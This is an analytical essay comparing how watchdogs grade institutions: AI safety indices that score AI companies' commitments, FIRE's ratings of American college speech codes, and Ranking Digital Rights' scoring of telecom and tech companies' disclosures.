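A few indicators revealed almost nothing about how the companies compare. All 16 companies passed the one on reporting what their models can do, which a company would do anyway to sell them. None passed the one on helping citizens to understand AI. A watchdog may want to keep an indicator that every company fails, as a way of stating a demand, but it has less reason to keep one that companies would pass anyway.

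### What a zero means

The companies did worst on securing model weights. The commitment had three indicators: whether the company protects the weights with suitable security, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. The average was 17%, or 8 of the 48 possible points. The final paper also gives 22.9% in its results, which doesn't match those points.

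Eleven AI companies scored zero, but the reasons for those scores don't show that the companies left their models unguarded. Wang and colleagues found nothing relevant for Adobe. IBM sells this kind of security to its clients but does not clearly disclose using it when training its own Granite models. Cohere restricts access to its cloud systems, but the researchers did not count that as restricting access to weights. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had started.

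Under the scoring rules, a zero means only that the search did not find enough documentation. The researchers accept that a company might keep its promise without publishing proof, and that disclosing too much about security would weaken it. They also point out that at least one company passed each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. This is a good reason to ask them to disclose more, but it doesn't show that they have failed to act.

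A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction when keeping the promise would leave a public trace. A bug bounty has to be public to work, because outsiders won't report flaws to a programme they have never heard of, so a zero is fairly strong evidence that the company has done nothing. A programme for detecting insider threats works just as well in secret, perhaps better, so a zero there is very weak evidence that the company hasn't acted.

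A watchdog could deal with this by recording "kept", "broken" and "no evidence" separately. It would then report that the companies had kept between 17% and 100% of the commitment on model weights, assuming that what they published was true. That range is more accurate but much less useful for putting pressure on companies. There is also a case for keeping the harsher rule, because giving companies the benefit of the doubt whenever they publish nothing would again reward silence.

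### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies mainly on an absolute standard. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and divides 37 indicators among six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
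- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of the published policy.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, research and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey and signing the Seoul commitments are two of the 37 indicators, so the Index gives some credit for making promises as well as for keeping them.

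Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. Each reviewer reads the evidence in the domains that match his or her expertise and gives each company one letter grade per domain, deciding privately how much each indicator should count instead of scoring the 37 indicators individually. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, and the six domain scores into an overall score. It uses the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with pluses and minuses adding or subtracting about 0.3.

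| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
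| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The standard is absolute, so a company gains little by promising nothing. DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework and got an F in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none either, but reviewers raised their grades slightly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework but got only a D, one step above them, because reviewers found that no specific person had authority to act on its thresholds.

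The Index's reviewers could also use evidence that the White House study excluded. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because it had announced partnerships. One of the Index's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. The verdicts differ because Wang and colleagues looked for constructive steps in Meta's own documents, while the Index's reviewers looked for evidence of harm from any source, so neither verdict is a mistake.

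### Checking the arithmetic

Readers can partly check the overall scores by converting the letter grades back into numbers. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, whereas the institute published 2.66.

The most likely explanation is rounding. The institute gives a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value, so a score can be a few tenths of a point above the letter shown. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). If each domain score is also a little above its letter's value, the true average is higher than 2.55. The same calculation gives a figure below the published score for all nine companies, which is consistent with the institute always rounding down.

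The rounding affects the headlines, so the numerical scores are a better guide than the letters. The institute stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed. If it had rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The institute also isn't entirely consistent, since it gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its written results.

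Changing the weights of the six domains would not change the order of the top four companies if only their letter grades were counted. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. There is one small exception if the hidden decimal scores are counted. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ on risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads there, so a scheme that counted almost nothing else could put OpenAI first.

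Weights matter more in the lower ranks. If current harms counted for half of the total and the other domains for a tenth each, Meta's letter grades would give it a score of 0.91, and it would drop from fourth to sixth, behind Alibaba Cloud (1.09) and Z.ai (1.02). DeepSeek would also overtake xAI. If existential safety had half the weight instead, Meta would stay fourth and xAI would stay ahead of DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart in the published scores, and they change places if the ranking is calculated from the letter grades, so it makes more sense to call them tied.

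### Objections to the graders

Nobody outside the institute can run the same test on the weights reviewers apply within a domain, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The reviewers seem to have used the evidence inconsistently. They explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although several companies had dropped earlier bans on military work and xAI had promised to serve the military "without ideological constraints". When judging how companies with little published information treat whistleblowers, some reviewers found little to assess, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. The second approach could benefit companies that disclose little.

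The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that letting experts use their judgement can make grades less consistent. It accepts this because experts can give more weight to what matters most, which the White House study could not do because its 30 points counted equally. A watchdog could keep most of that benefit and still let outsiders check the result by publishing each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewer.

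Others object to the choice of reviewers. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Some of the indicators are open to the same objection. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could have excellent safety practices and still disagree with the call.

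The Future of Life Institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It says they are volunteers and must grade companies against fixed descriptions of good and bad performance rather than against each other. The institute publishes the evidence the reviewers saw. It also gave them a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, because companies in China may make fewer voluntary promises when they expect the state to set the rules.

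These safeguards limit favouritism more than they limit the effect of opinions the whole panel shares. If the panel is more worried about AI than most experts are, it will probably grade every company too low, but the order of the companies may still be about right. A sceptical reader could reasonably trust the ranking more than the letter grades, except where the panel's views bear on a particular company's politics, as they do in the indicator on lobbying over safety laws.

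A different panel would face the same shortage of evidence. The institute states that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For that reason, it left out investment in protecting model weights, which companies rarely disclose, and looked instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. The institute's choice is fairer to a company that protects its weights without disclosing how, but it puts no pressure on a careless company to improve.

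Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so its customers can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. It argues that outsiders can scrutinise open models, while a few closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint is partly justified. One of the 37 indicators covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company can do little to prevent this once anyone can download the weights. But most of the other indicators have nothing to do with openness. A company with open models can still test them for dangerous abilities before release, publish a whistleblowing policy and answer a survey. Z.ai has also released open models, and it got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

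Mistral also does badly when measured against its own commitments. Wang and colleagues record that it signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, but two years after signing, the Future of Life Institute found that it still had none.

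## Helping an institution rewrite its rules: campus speech codes

Graders of AI companies often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. FIRE mostly avoids this problem because it rates only the written rules of American colleges, which are usually public, in a student handbook or on a website. It has published these ratings since 2006, and it also helps colleges redraft the rules it marks down. This makes it a good case for studying how a watchdog gets an institution's rules changed, and how weak a guide the new rules may be to the institution's conduct.

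### What the lights mean

FIRE gives a red light to any college with at least one policy that clearly and substantially restricts free speech. The restriction has to be obvious from the policy's wording, regardless of how administrators apply it. Examples in FIRE's first report included a ban on "patronizing remarks" at Davidson College and one on "[b]ehavior that annoys" at William Paterson University. A yellow light covers vague rules that an administrator could easily apply to protected speech, and clear restrictions on fairly narrow kinds of speech. A green light means FIRE found no serious threat to speech in the college's rules.

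A single red policy makes the whole college red, however good its other policies are. So a college can sometimes move up to yellow by changing one clause, but it has to fix every serious problem to reach green.

FIRE also gives a red light to a college that requires a login and password to read its speech rules. Lake Superior State University in Michigan got one automatically for keeping its student handbook behind a password (LaPlante, 2026, *Free speech policies*). FIRE reasons that applicants and their parents can't weigh rules they can't see. Without this provision, a college could also escape a bad rating by hiding the offending policy.

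Colleges with a "Warning" label for ranking other values above free speech include Hillsdale and Pepperdine, both conservative Christian institutions, and the military academy at West Point (The Washington Times, 2025). A college does not get the label just for being religious. Villanova, a Catholic university, had a red light instead in 2025, and FIRE criticised its ban on student flyers that offend "good taste".

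A private college with a red light could also lose it by renouncing free speech and keeping its rules, because FIRE would then give it the label instead. Few colleges seem to have done this. In 2006 FIRE left 6 of 334 colleges unrated because they openly ranked other values above free speech, and in 2026 it gave the label to 10 of 493, about 2% both times.

### The long fall in red lights

| Report | Colleges | Red | Yellow | Green | Unrated or Warning |
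|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 334 | 229 (68.6%) | 91 (27.2%) | 8 (2.4%) | 6 |
| 2024 | 489 | 98 (20.0%) | 320 (65.4%) | 63 (12.9%) | 8 |
| 2025 | 490 | 72 (14.7%) | 337 (68.8%) | 73 (14.9%) | 8 |
| 2026 | 493 | 65 (13.2%) | 342 (69.4%) | 76 (15.4%) | 10 |

The red share rose to 75% in 2007 before it started to fall, but colleges didn't necessarily become stricter that year. In FIRE's *Unlawful Speech Codes Thrive at Schools Nationwide* (2007), the group's president said that more money and better research methods had helped it find codes it missed in the previous report. The 2006 figure was therefore probably too low.

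The share then fell for 15 years in a row, dropping below half in 2016, when FIRE put it at 49.3%. It rose again in the 2023 and 2024 reports. FIRE blamed the increases largely on harassment policies broad enough to catch protected speech. The trend reversed in 2025, and green lights outnumbered red ones for the first time.

FIRE rated about 160 more colleges in 2026 than in 2006, so the two percentages don't describe the same group. But the larger sample can't explain most of the fall, because the number of red lights also dropped, from 229 to 65. If FIRE still rates all 334 of the original colleges, their red share would be only 19% even if all 65 red lights were among them.

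Most of the improvement was from red to yellow. Between 2006 and 2026, the share of colleges rated red fell by 55 percentage points, while the share rated yellow rose by 42 and the share rated green by 13. Of the 26 colleges that moved off the red list in the 2025 report, 25 went to yellow. This is consistent with colleges doing the least that will improve their rating, though some may be partway through a longer revision.

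Some old codes, or at least old ratings, have also lasted. FIRE's 2006 announcement quoted rules from 13 red-light colleges, and four of those colleges (Caltech, Macalester, Furman and Saint Cloud State) were on the red list in 2025.

The scholar Jon Gould, who disputes FIRE's reading of the rules, studied speech policies at 100 colleges and found that only 23% had rules inconsistent with the First Amendment, or 9% after he left out private colleges, which the amendment doesn't bind. FIRE replied in *Gould’s Methodological Critique* that he had looked at too few kinds of policy. FIRE reads harassment codes and computer rules as well as codes about hateful speech, because administrators punish students under all of them. It also objects to a bad clause even when a nearby sentence praises free expression.

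FIRE has the stronger argument on scope, since a student punished under a harassment code is no better off than one punished under a speech code. Its claim that its larger sample made it more accurate is weaker, because Gould drew his colleges at random, whereas FIRE's list leaned towards highly ranked and large public institutions. Gould's data were also years older. The dispute is mostly about how many codes were bad at the start, so a reader who thinks FIRE is too strict can still accept that the codes have become narrower.

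### Public and private colleges

In 2026, 9.8% of public colleges had red light ratings, compared with 24.6% of private ones (Jessop, 2026, *Two universities get 'green light' for free speech codes*). Since the First Amendment binds only public colleges, this gap suggests that a legal duty works better than a promise.

The earlier reports make that conclusion less certain. Campus Safety's *Report Finds Rampant Censorship at American Colleges and Universities* recorded red lights at more than 73% of public universities in 2006, a higher share than among all colleges, even though the First Amendment bound public universities just as firmly then. In the 2014 report, public and private colleges were still close, at 57.6% and 61.5%, according to Campus Safety's *FIRE Report*. The large gap opened only later, so the legal duty can't have produced it alone.

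Between the 2013 and 2026 reports, the share of public colleges rated red fell by 52 percentage points, from 61.6% to 9.8%, while the share of private colleges rated red fell by 39 points, from 63.4% to 24.6%. If public colleges would otherwise have had the same drop as private ones, roughly 13 of their 52 points came from something specific to public institutions.

That could be the threat of a First Amendment lawsuit, but it could equally be pressure from state legislatures, which fund public universities, or the ability of one governing board to rewrite the rules of several campuses at once. The private colleges may also care less about a poor rating, because many of them are prestigious. FIRE built its list from the top of a national magazine's rankings and then added large public universities. The private colleges' own fall is perhaps more interesting to other watchdogs, because the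 First Amendment doesn't bind those colleges.

### How a college gets from red to green

A revision usually starts when FIRE writes to a college about its rating, or the college asks FIRE to explain it. FIRE, which does not charge for its help, identifies the offending clauses and explains what protected speech each could restrict. It also publishes a model code of student conduct and model speech policies that a college can borrow from. The college's lawyers redraft the text, often with FIRE's staff, and FIRE then rates the new version.

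Nicholls State University in Louisiana, for example, used to threaten penalties for a "hateful action", which could include expression that mocked a person or group. FIRE pointed out that the rule could cover an off-colour joke. The university narrowed it to true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action, discriminatory harassment and defamation, and its FIRE rating went from red to yellow, according to the columnist Hillyer. The university can still punish a student who threatens a classmate, but administrators have much less scope to punish speech that offends them.

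Louisiana Tech improved more than any other college in the 2025 report, moving from a red light to a green light. A Louisiana Tech spokesperson told The College Fix, for its article *Tired of getting dinged by FIRE*, that the change began when Jim Henderson, then president of the University of Louisiana system, asked FIRE why eight of the system's nine institutions had yellow or red lights.

In the summer of 2023, Louisiana Tech had a dozen policies that restricted speech, and FIRE sent it a memorandum analysing them. That winter the university removed a sexual misconduct provision that endangered protected speech, which earned it a yellow light rating. In the first three months of 2024, it revised 11 more policies with FIRE's help. For example, the rule on room decorations now bans only materials that create a fire hazard or break another university policy, regardless of their message. Student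 groups can no longer lose permission to put up a sign because of its viewpoint, and students can post on a designated bulletin board without permission. The university received a green light, FIRE's top rating, in April 2024. FIRE's *Louisiana Tech earns top rating for free speech* (2024), the source for this account, adds that the group had helped revise 32 policies across the university system in nearly two years.

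This is unusually good evidence that FIRE's ratings prompted the changes, because Henderson asked about the ratings themselves and the university revised the policies that FIRE had analysed. But Henderson was also an unusually willing partner. In August 2016, when he ran Northwestern State University, also in Louisiana, FIRE named its demonstration rules "Speech Code of the Month" for limiting protests to one two-hour period a week. FIRE's *Northwestern State Improves Speech Code Rating by Quickly Revising Problematic Policy* describes how the university dropped the time limit and softened the other rules within days. A watchdog should not expect a president who thinks the rules are fine to act as quickly.

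Louisiana Tech's improvement also looks a little less dramatic because, as Hillyer notes, the university had only recently fallen from yellow to red. The first step up therefore returned it to its earlier rating. Despite Henderson's interest, another campus in the system, the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, was still rated red in 2025.

### Dartmouth's ten-year detour

Dartmouth College, a private university in New Hampshire, shows what can happen when a college isn't interested in help with its rules. FIRE first raised its rating from red to green in 2005. In January 2013, after a student spoke mock Chinese to Asian students in a cafeteria, Dartmouth introduced a protocol for reporting "bias incidents". FIRE objected in a letter the next month, repeated its warnings, and eventually withdrew the green rating.

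The protocol stayed in place for about a decade, and Dartmouth dropped it only after a new president, Sian Leah Beilock, arrived in 2023. FIRE restored the green light rating on 16 September 2024 after working with the college on its policies, according to *FIRE improves Dartmouth’s speech code rating following changes to College speech policies* (2024) in The Dartmouth, the student newspaper. The paper also reported mixed reactions on campus.

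FIRE had made the same complaint for years, so the change of president explains the timing better than the rating does. FIRE probably helped by keeping the objection on record and knowing what the new text should look like when somebody wanted one. Counting improved ratings would show a success in 2024 but omit the ten years in which FIRE's warnings failed.

Some of FIRE's work never appears in such a tally. Ryan Ansloan, who wrote the 2025 and 2026 reports, told The College Fix that the group often contacts colleges about draft or newly adopted policies before anyone can enforce them. If a college drops a bad draft, its rating stays the same.

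### One text for nine universities

Persuading colleges one by one is slow, but in Massachusetts a single revision changed the rules at several of them. Nine state universities there share a plan on discrimination and harassment, which the Massachusetts Board of Higher Education approves. The earlier version, Massachusetts State Universities' *Equal Opportunity, Diversity and Affirmative Action Plan* (2018), defined discriminatory harassment so broadly that a student would have had trouble knowing what it covered. The definition included verbal conduct, based on a protected characteristic, that "otherwise unreasonably adversely affects" someone's opportunities at work or in education.

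The board approved a new plan on 1 August 2024. FIRE reported that the plan removed problematic language from the definitions and examples of harassment, and that multiple universities improved their ratings as a result. Westfield State, one of the nine, still had a red rating in 2025. The most likely explanation is that it has another red-rated policy of its own, which the shared plan didn't change.

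FIRE doesn't say that it caused this revision, and the board gave The College Fix no comment. New federal rules on sex discrimination in education, issued under Title IX, are a strong rival explanation. They took effect on the same day as the plan, so the universities had to rewrite much of their harassment policy anyway. According to Massachusetts State Universities' *Title IX Sexual Harassment Policy* (2025), the universities brought back their previous sexual harassment policy after a federal court in Kentucky struck the rules down in January 2025. The universities seem to have changed their text to follow federal law both when the rules took effect and when they were struck down.

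A central board is still an attractive target for a watchdog with a small staff because the board can change several institutions' rules with one vote, though that vote could also make all those rules worse.

### FIRE among other pressures

FIRE is fairly candid about the other influences on speech codes. When it announced its latest ratings, FIRE (2026) credited scrutiny from state and federal governments, alumni groups and organisations like itself, as well as falling public trust in universities. Several of the colleges that improved had worked closely with FIRE. Ansloan also named Donald Trump's re-election and the investigations, lawsuits and changes in research funding that followed. A year earlier he had told The College Fix that federal pressure "likely outweighs any other when it is fully brought to bear on a campus". These statements deserve some weight because a campaign group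 gains nothing by playing down its own influence.

Federal pressure can't explain the whole record. The red share fell from 75% to 49.3% between 2007 and 2016, and in 2016 FIRE complained that the Department of Education was pushing colleges to restrict speech more. Louisiana Tech and Dartmouth reached green before the November 2024 election. Henderson told The Washington Times that his university's work was "not in reaction to any pressure from state or federal policy". University presidents have an obvious motive to deny such pressure, but the dates support him, at least about the Trump administration.

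Scholars who spoke to the newspaper drew opposite conclusions from the same ratings. Josh Blackman, a law professor in Houston, thought they confirmed that the administration's efforts were working. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education at the University of Pennsylvania, thought colleges had improved despite an administration that was itself attacking free expression. The ratings can't show who is right, because they cover only the text of a college's policies, not why the college changed them.

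The effect of lawsuits is harder to separate from that of FIRE's work, since FIRE has organised some of them. By 2007 its litigation project had helped to defeat codes at four institutions. One was Shippensburg University. In 2026 it was one of only two colleges with a green light among the 31 that FIRE rated in Pennsylvania. But a court victory over one college did not make the others comply. In 2007, after decades of rulings against similar codes, 79% of public universities still had red lights. A ratings list may have helped by letting each university's lawyers see that their own code resembled one a judge had struck down.

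FIRE also lobbies state legislatures. Its *Students don’t know their free speech rights* describes a model bill FIRE drafted that would require public universities to teach new students about their First Amendment rights. Some of the "state pressure" on colleges may therefore come indirectly from FIRE. Ansloan adds that students, alumni, trustees and faculty often prompt officials to look at a campus.

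There is good evidence that FIRE shaped the wording of speech codes at particular colleges, and reasonable evidence that its long campaign contributed to the decline in restrictive codes before 2022. Since 2025, governments have probably had more influence than FIRE. Researchers could estimate FIRE's effect much more precisely if it published whether and when it contacted each college it rates, because they could then compare the colleges it contacted with the rest.

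### Better rules and freer speech

The ratings don't measure how a college applies its rules, so a university can have a green-light rating while its dean investigates a student for a lawful opinion. Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional scholar at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, credits FIRE with years of improvement in written policies but told The Washington Times that the problem is "uneven, asymmetric or non-enforcement".

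A university's written rules can also improve after its practice already has. Henderson said that Northwestern State had not enforced its old demonstration rules for nearly two years when FIRE attacked them, and that the new rules reflected what the university already did (The Washington Times, 2016). The revision may still have helped a little, because a student who read the old handbook would not have known that the two-hour limit was no longer enforced, and might have decided not to demonstrate.

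FIRE tries to capture conduct separately in its College Free Speech Rankings, published with the survey firm College Pulse. The rankings combine students' answers about their campus with recent speech controversies and the college's policies. In the 2026 edition, 166 of 257 colleges failed by scoring below 60 out of 100, according to The Dartmouth's *Dartmouth ranks highest in Ivy League for free speech according to FIRE* (2025). Only about 15% of colleges had a red light that year, so many colleges whose rules avoided a red light must have failed.

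Colleges did better in the next edition, in which 121 of 261 failed and the average score of 61.4 was the highest in seven years, according to Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida university speech ranks above national average, damaged by incidents*. A college can still fall far in the ranking because of what its administrators do. The University of Florida dropped from 45th to 119th after it deactivated its College Republicans chapter over a photograph of members making a Nazi salute and stripped a retired professor of his emeritus title over social media posts.

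Checking whether green-light colleges rank higher is a poor test of the value of good rules, because the light ratings already count toward the ranking. FIRE's *Methodology 2026* gives a college five points for a green light and takes away five for a yellow one. It adds three for an official policy of neutrality on political questions.

Dartmouth gained points for both its green light rating and its neutrality policy. It rose 189 places to 35th, with a score of 67.6, and FIRE's *Dartmouth College* attributes the jump to its policy changes. With a yellow light and no neutrality policy, it would have scored 54.6 and failed. Dartmouth would have earned those 13 points even if its students had noticed no difference. FIRE has the data for a fairer test, which would remove the points for policies and check whether students' answers improved more at colleges that had rewritten their codes than at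 those that had not.

Other surveys give little sign that better codes have made students feel free. In 2016, 73% of college students called free speech secure. By 2026 only 37% did, according to a Knight Foundation and Ipsos survey of more than 1,000 students reported in *Survey* (Palmer, 2026). Over the same decade, the share of colleges with red lights fell from about half to 13%. The lights are therefore a poor measure of how free students feel. These figures don't prove that the new codes failed, because students may have been thinking more of the national government than of their handbooks.

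### Graders with other yardsticks

FIRE's idea of free speech is open to dispute. Its rankings mark colleges down when students heckle speakers or get events cancelled. Charles Walker, a retired lawyer quoted by LaPlante, argues that disruptive, nonviolent protest is central to free-speech law and that FIRE prefers something closer to "a polite debating exercise".

In September 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International USA assessed how colleges had treated protesters since October 2023. They drew on records, media reports and surveys, and concluded that officials and administrators had taken excessive action that fell disproportionately on pro-Palestinian students and staff (Blake, 2026, *Colleges Adopted ‘Systemic Suppression’ of Protesters, New Investigation Shows*). Their investigation covers much of the period in which FIRE recorded its lowest ever number of red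 lights. The two findings are compatible because FIRE gives red lights for written policies, not for how colleges treat protesters.

Since 2024, the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has given some of the same colleges letter grades for how they deal with antisemitism. A college can often satisfy both graders, for instance by promptly punishing threats against Jewish students under a narrow rule that applies to everyone. Satisfying both is harder when speech frightens or insults people without threatening them. Suppose students chant a slogan at a lawful rally and many Jewish students hear it as a call for violence. A broader harassment rule would let the college act, and might look like progress to a grader concerned with antisemitism, but the college could lose its green light.

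When Congress held hearings on campus antisemitism, FIRE warned that colleges were reconsidering their speech codes and might make bad policies worse. A college under pressure from both sides may follow whichever grader its donors or legislators care about, or leave the rule vague enough for each grader to read it favourably. FIRE's yellow light rating is largely for vague rules like these, and more than two-thirds of the colleges it rates have that rating.

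## Scoring the same companies year after year: digital rights rankings

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) also grades published text, but in far more detail than FIRE does. Its researchers check more than 300 aspects of each technology or telephone company's policies, and they have reviewed many of the same companies repeatedly since 2017. Their records show what each company started or stopped disclosing, and roughly when.

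### From ten answers to one score

RDR uses 58 indicators in three categories. The 11 governance indicators cover matters such as whether a company's board oversees privacy. The 24 freedom of expression indicators cover topics including content rules, government demands for censorship, and network shutdowns, in which an operator cuts off internet access in an area. The 23 privacy indicators cover what a company collects about its users, how it protects that information, and who else gets it.

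Each indicator has one or more questions, called elements. Full disclosure earns 100 points, partial disclosure 50 and no disclosure zero, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*. RDR leaves out elements that don't apply to a company and averages the rest.

One indicator in the *2020 Indicators* from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has ten elements covering data about government demands for user information. Suppose RDR applies them to Tarn Telecom's first report on such demands.

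| Element | Tarn's report | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demands by country | Yes | 100 |
| Separate figures for stored data and live interception | No | 0 |
| Number of accounts affected | No | 0 |
| Whether demands sought the content of messages | No | 0 |
| Legal authority behind the demands | Some countries only | 50 |
| Court orders included | Yes | 100 |
| Number of demands obeyed, by category | One total only | 50 |
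| Kinds of demand the law forbids Tarn to disclose | No | 0 |
| New figures at least once a year | Yes | 100 |
| Data available as a structured file | No | 0 |
| **Average** | | **40** |

Tarn scores 40% on this indicator. The overall score is an average across indicators, so if all 58 applied to Tarn, this result would add about 0.7 points to it. The equal weights also give Tarn more incentive to upload its figures as a spreadsheet, which would add ten points to its score on the indicator, than to break down the demands it obeyed. That would add only five, even though customers would learn much more from the breakdown.

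RDR makes no allowance for national law. If a government forbids Tarn to publish exact figures, Tarn still loses the points, and RDR encourages it to argue for a better law. This is hard on companies in repressive countries, but they can often disclose more than they do. The Emirati company e&, formerly Etisalat, would commit a crime by refusing a government order to block content. But according to Ranking Digital Rights' *e&*, no law stops it from explaining how it handles such orders.

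A more serious weakness is that RDR mostly evaluates a company's policies in its home market. For MTN, which has customers in 16 countries, that means South Africa. RDR's director, Jan Rydzak, said in RDR's *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) that telecom companies are "consistently less transparent outside their home markets". Their scores are therefore probably higher than they would be if RDR fully evaluated their other markets too.

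### Feedback and report cards

RDR tells each company about the evaluation before it starts and announces a cutoff date, after which new policies don't count. One team of researchers collects the evidence and a second team checks it. RDR's staff settle any differences, compare the results across companies and send each company its provisional scores. The company can object in writing or on a call, but RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a public document. Companies therefore have a reason to publish good practices they haven't disclosed, and their staff learn which disclosures would earn points.

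The cutoff can make a score out of date before it is published. X, formerly Twitter, got no credit in the 2025 index for a transparency report it published in September 2024, because the cutoff was in August. MTN got credit in the 2026 index for belonging to the Global Network Initiative, although it had left before the index came out. The initiative brings companies together with campaigners, academics and investors, and arranges independent assessments of how members handle government demands.

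Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) also publishes a report card for each company, with specific recommendations. In MTN's 2026 card, *MTN Group Limited*, RDR asks the company to disclose which kinds of ad targeting it prohibits and what profiles it infers about its customers.

Precise requests make later changes easier to trace. In its 2022 report card, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) asked the Spanish company Telefónica to strengthen its security practices. By the next edition, Telefónica had disclosed that it monitors employees' access to user information and had promised not to take legal action against people who report security flaws. RDR's *Telefónica, S.A* presents both as responses to RDR's recommendation. The match between the request and the changes supports that, though a company of Telefónica's size might have adopted these policies anyway.

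### What changed by 2020

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) reports that 17 of 22 companies had made improvements by its third index, in 2018, and 19 of 22 by its fourth, in 2019. A change in the scorecard can't explain the first figure, because RDR assessed the same companies with the same method in 2017 and 2018, according to its *2018 Research Process*. But a company that improved one disclosure counts as much in these figures as one that rewrote all its policies.

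RDR's founder, Rebecca MacKinnon, told DW Akademie (2018) that many of the 2018 changes were direct responses to the previous year's evaluation. She also expected scores to rise because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect and covered many of the same disclosures. The 2019 figure is therefore weaker evidence of RDR's influence than the 2018 one.

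The 2018 figure has a rival explanation too. The Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) points out that the telecom companies that improved most that year were GNI members. Several had joined only the year before. Membership may have pushed them to improve, or they may have joined because they already intended to.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR, 2019) reported that neither Etisalat nor the Qatari company Ooredoo published a privacy policy in 2019, although no law prevented it. A year earlier, MacKinnon had called publishing such policies "very low-hanging fruit." Both companies published policies in time for the 2020 index, after RDR had pointed out the gap in several report cards. This fits RDR's claim of influence, but the delay suggests that a low score put little pressure on either company.

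MTN credited RDR's standards in its first transparency report, which is one of the clearest acknowledgements of RDR's influence. But other groups also pressed MTN. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society groups call on MTN to improve policies & practice* (2020) records an open letter that several groups sent the company when it appointed a new chief executive.

Part of MTN's improvement was also short-lived. The first version of the report showed that Iran made by far the most demands for user data. MTN later replaced it with a version that left out those figures, according to Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*. MTN argues that its 49% stake in its Iranian affiliate, Irancell, doesn't let it influence management decisions.

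RDR's 2019 report card for Telefónica made three recommendations, on security, the handling of user information and transparency reporting, and the company carried out all of them. Its score still fell from 57% to 49% in 2020 because RDR had added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought Telefónica had got worse.

The most direct evidence that RDR caused changes still comes from the 2018 interviews, in which eight of 12 company representatives confirmed some. Besides the doubt about who agreed to talk, Ranking Digital Rights doesn't list the changes in its published summary or say whether the companies would have made them anyway. Representatives of four companies outside the index said either that it had influenced them or that they would probably use it within three years, but the summary doesn't separate the two groups.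 The interviews also came before the changes at MTN, Etisalat and Ooredoo, so they can't show why those happened.

### Investors and campaigners

RDR has tried to make its scores more effective by supplying them to people with influence over the companies. *2018 Investor Research Note* (MacKinnon and Brown, 2018) offered shareholders questions to ask. The fund companies Domini and Calvert used the index to inform investment decisions, and Arjuna Capital cited RDR's research in a shareholder resolution, a proposal that a company's owners vote on. RDR also points to several resolutions from 2018 and 2019 that called for stronger board oversight and reporting. It describes these only as consistent with its standards, and their sponsors may have made the same demands without reading the index.

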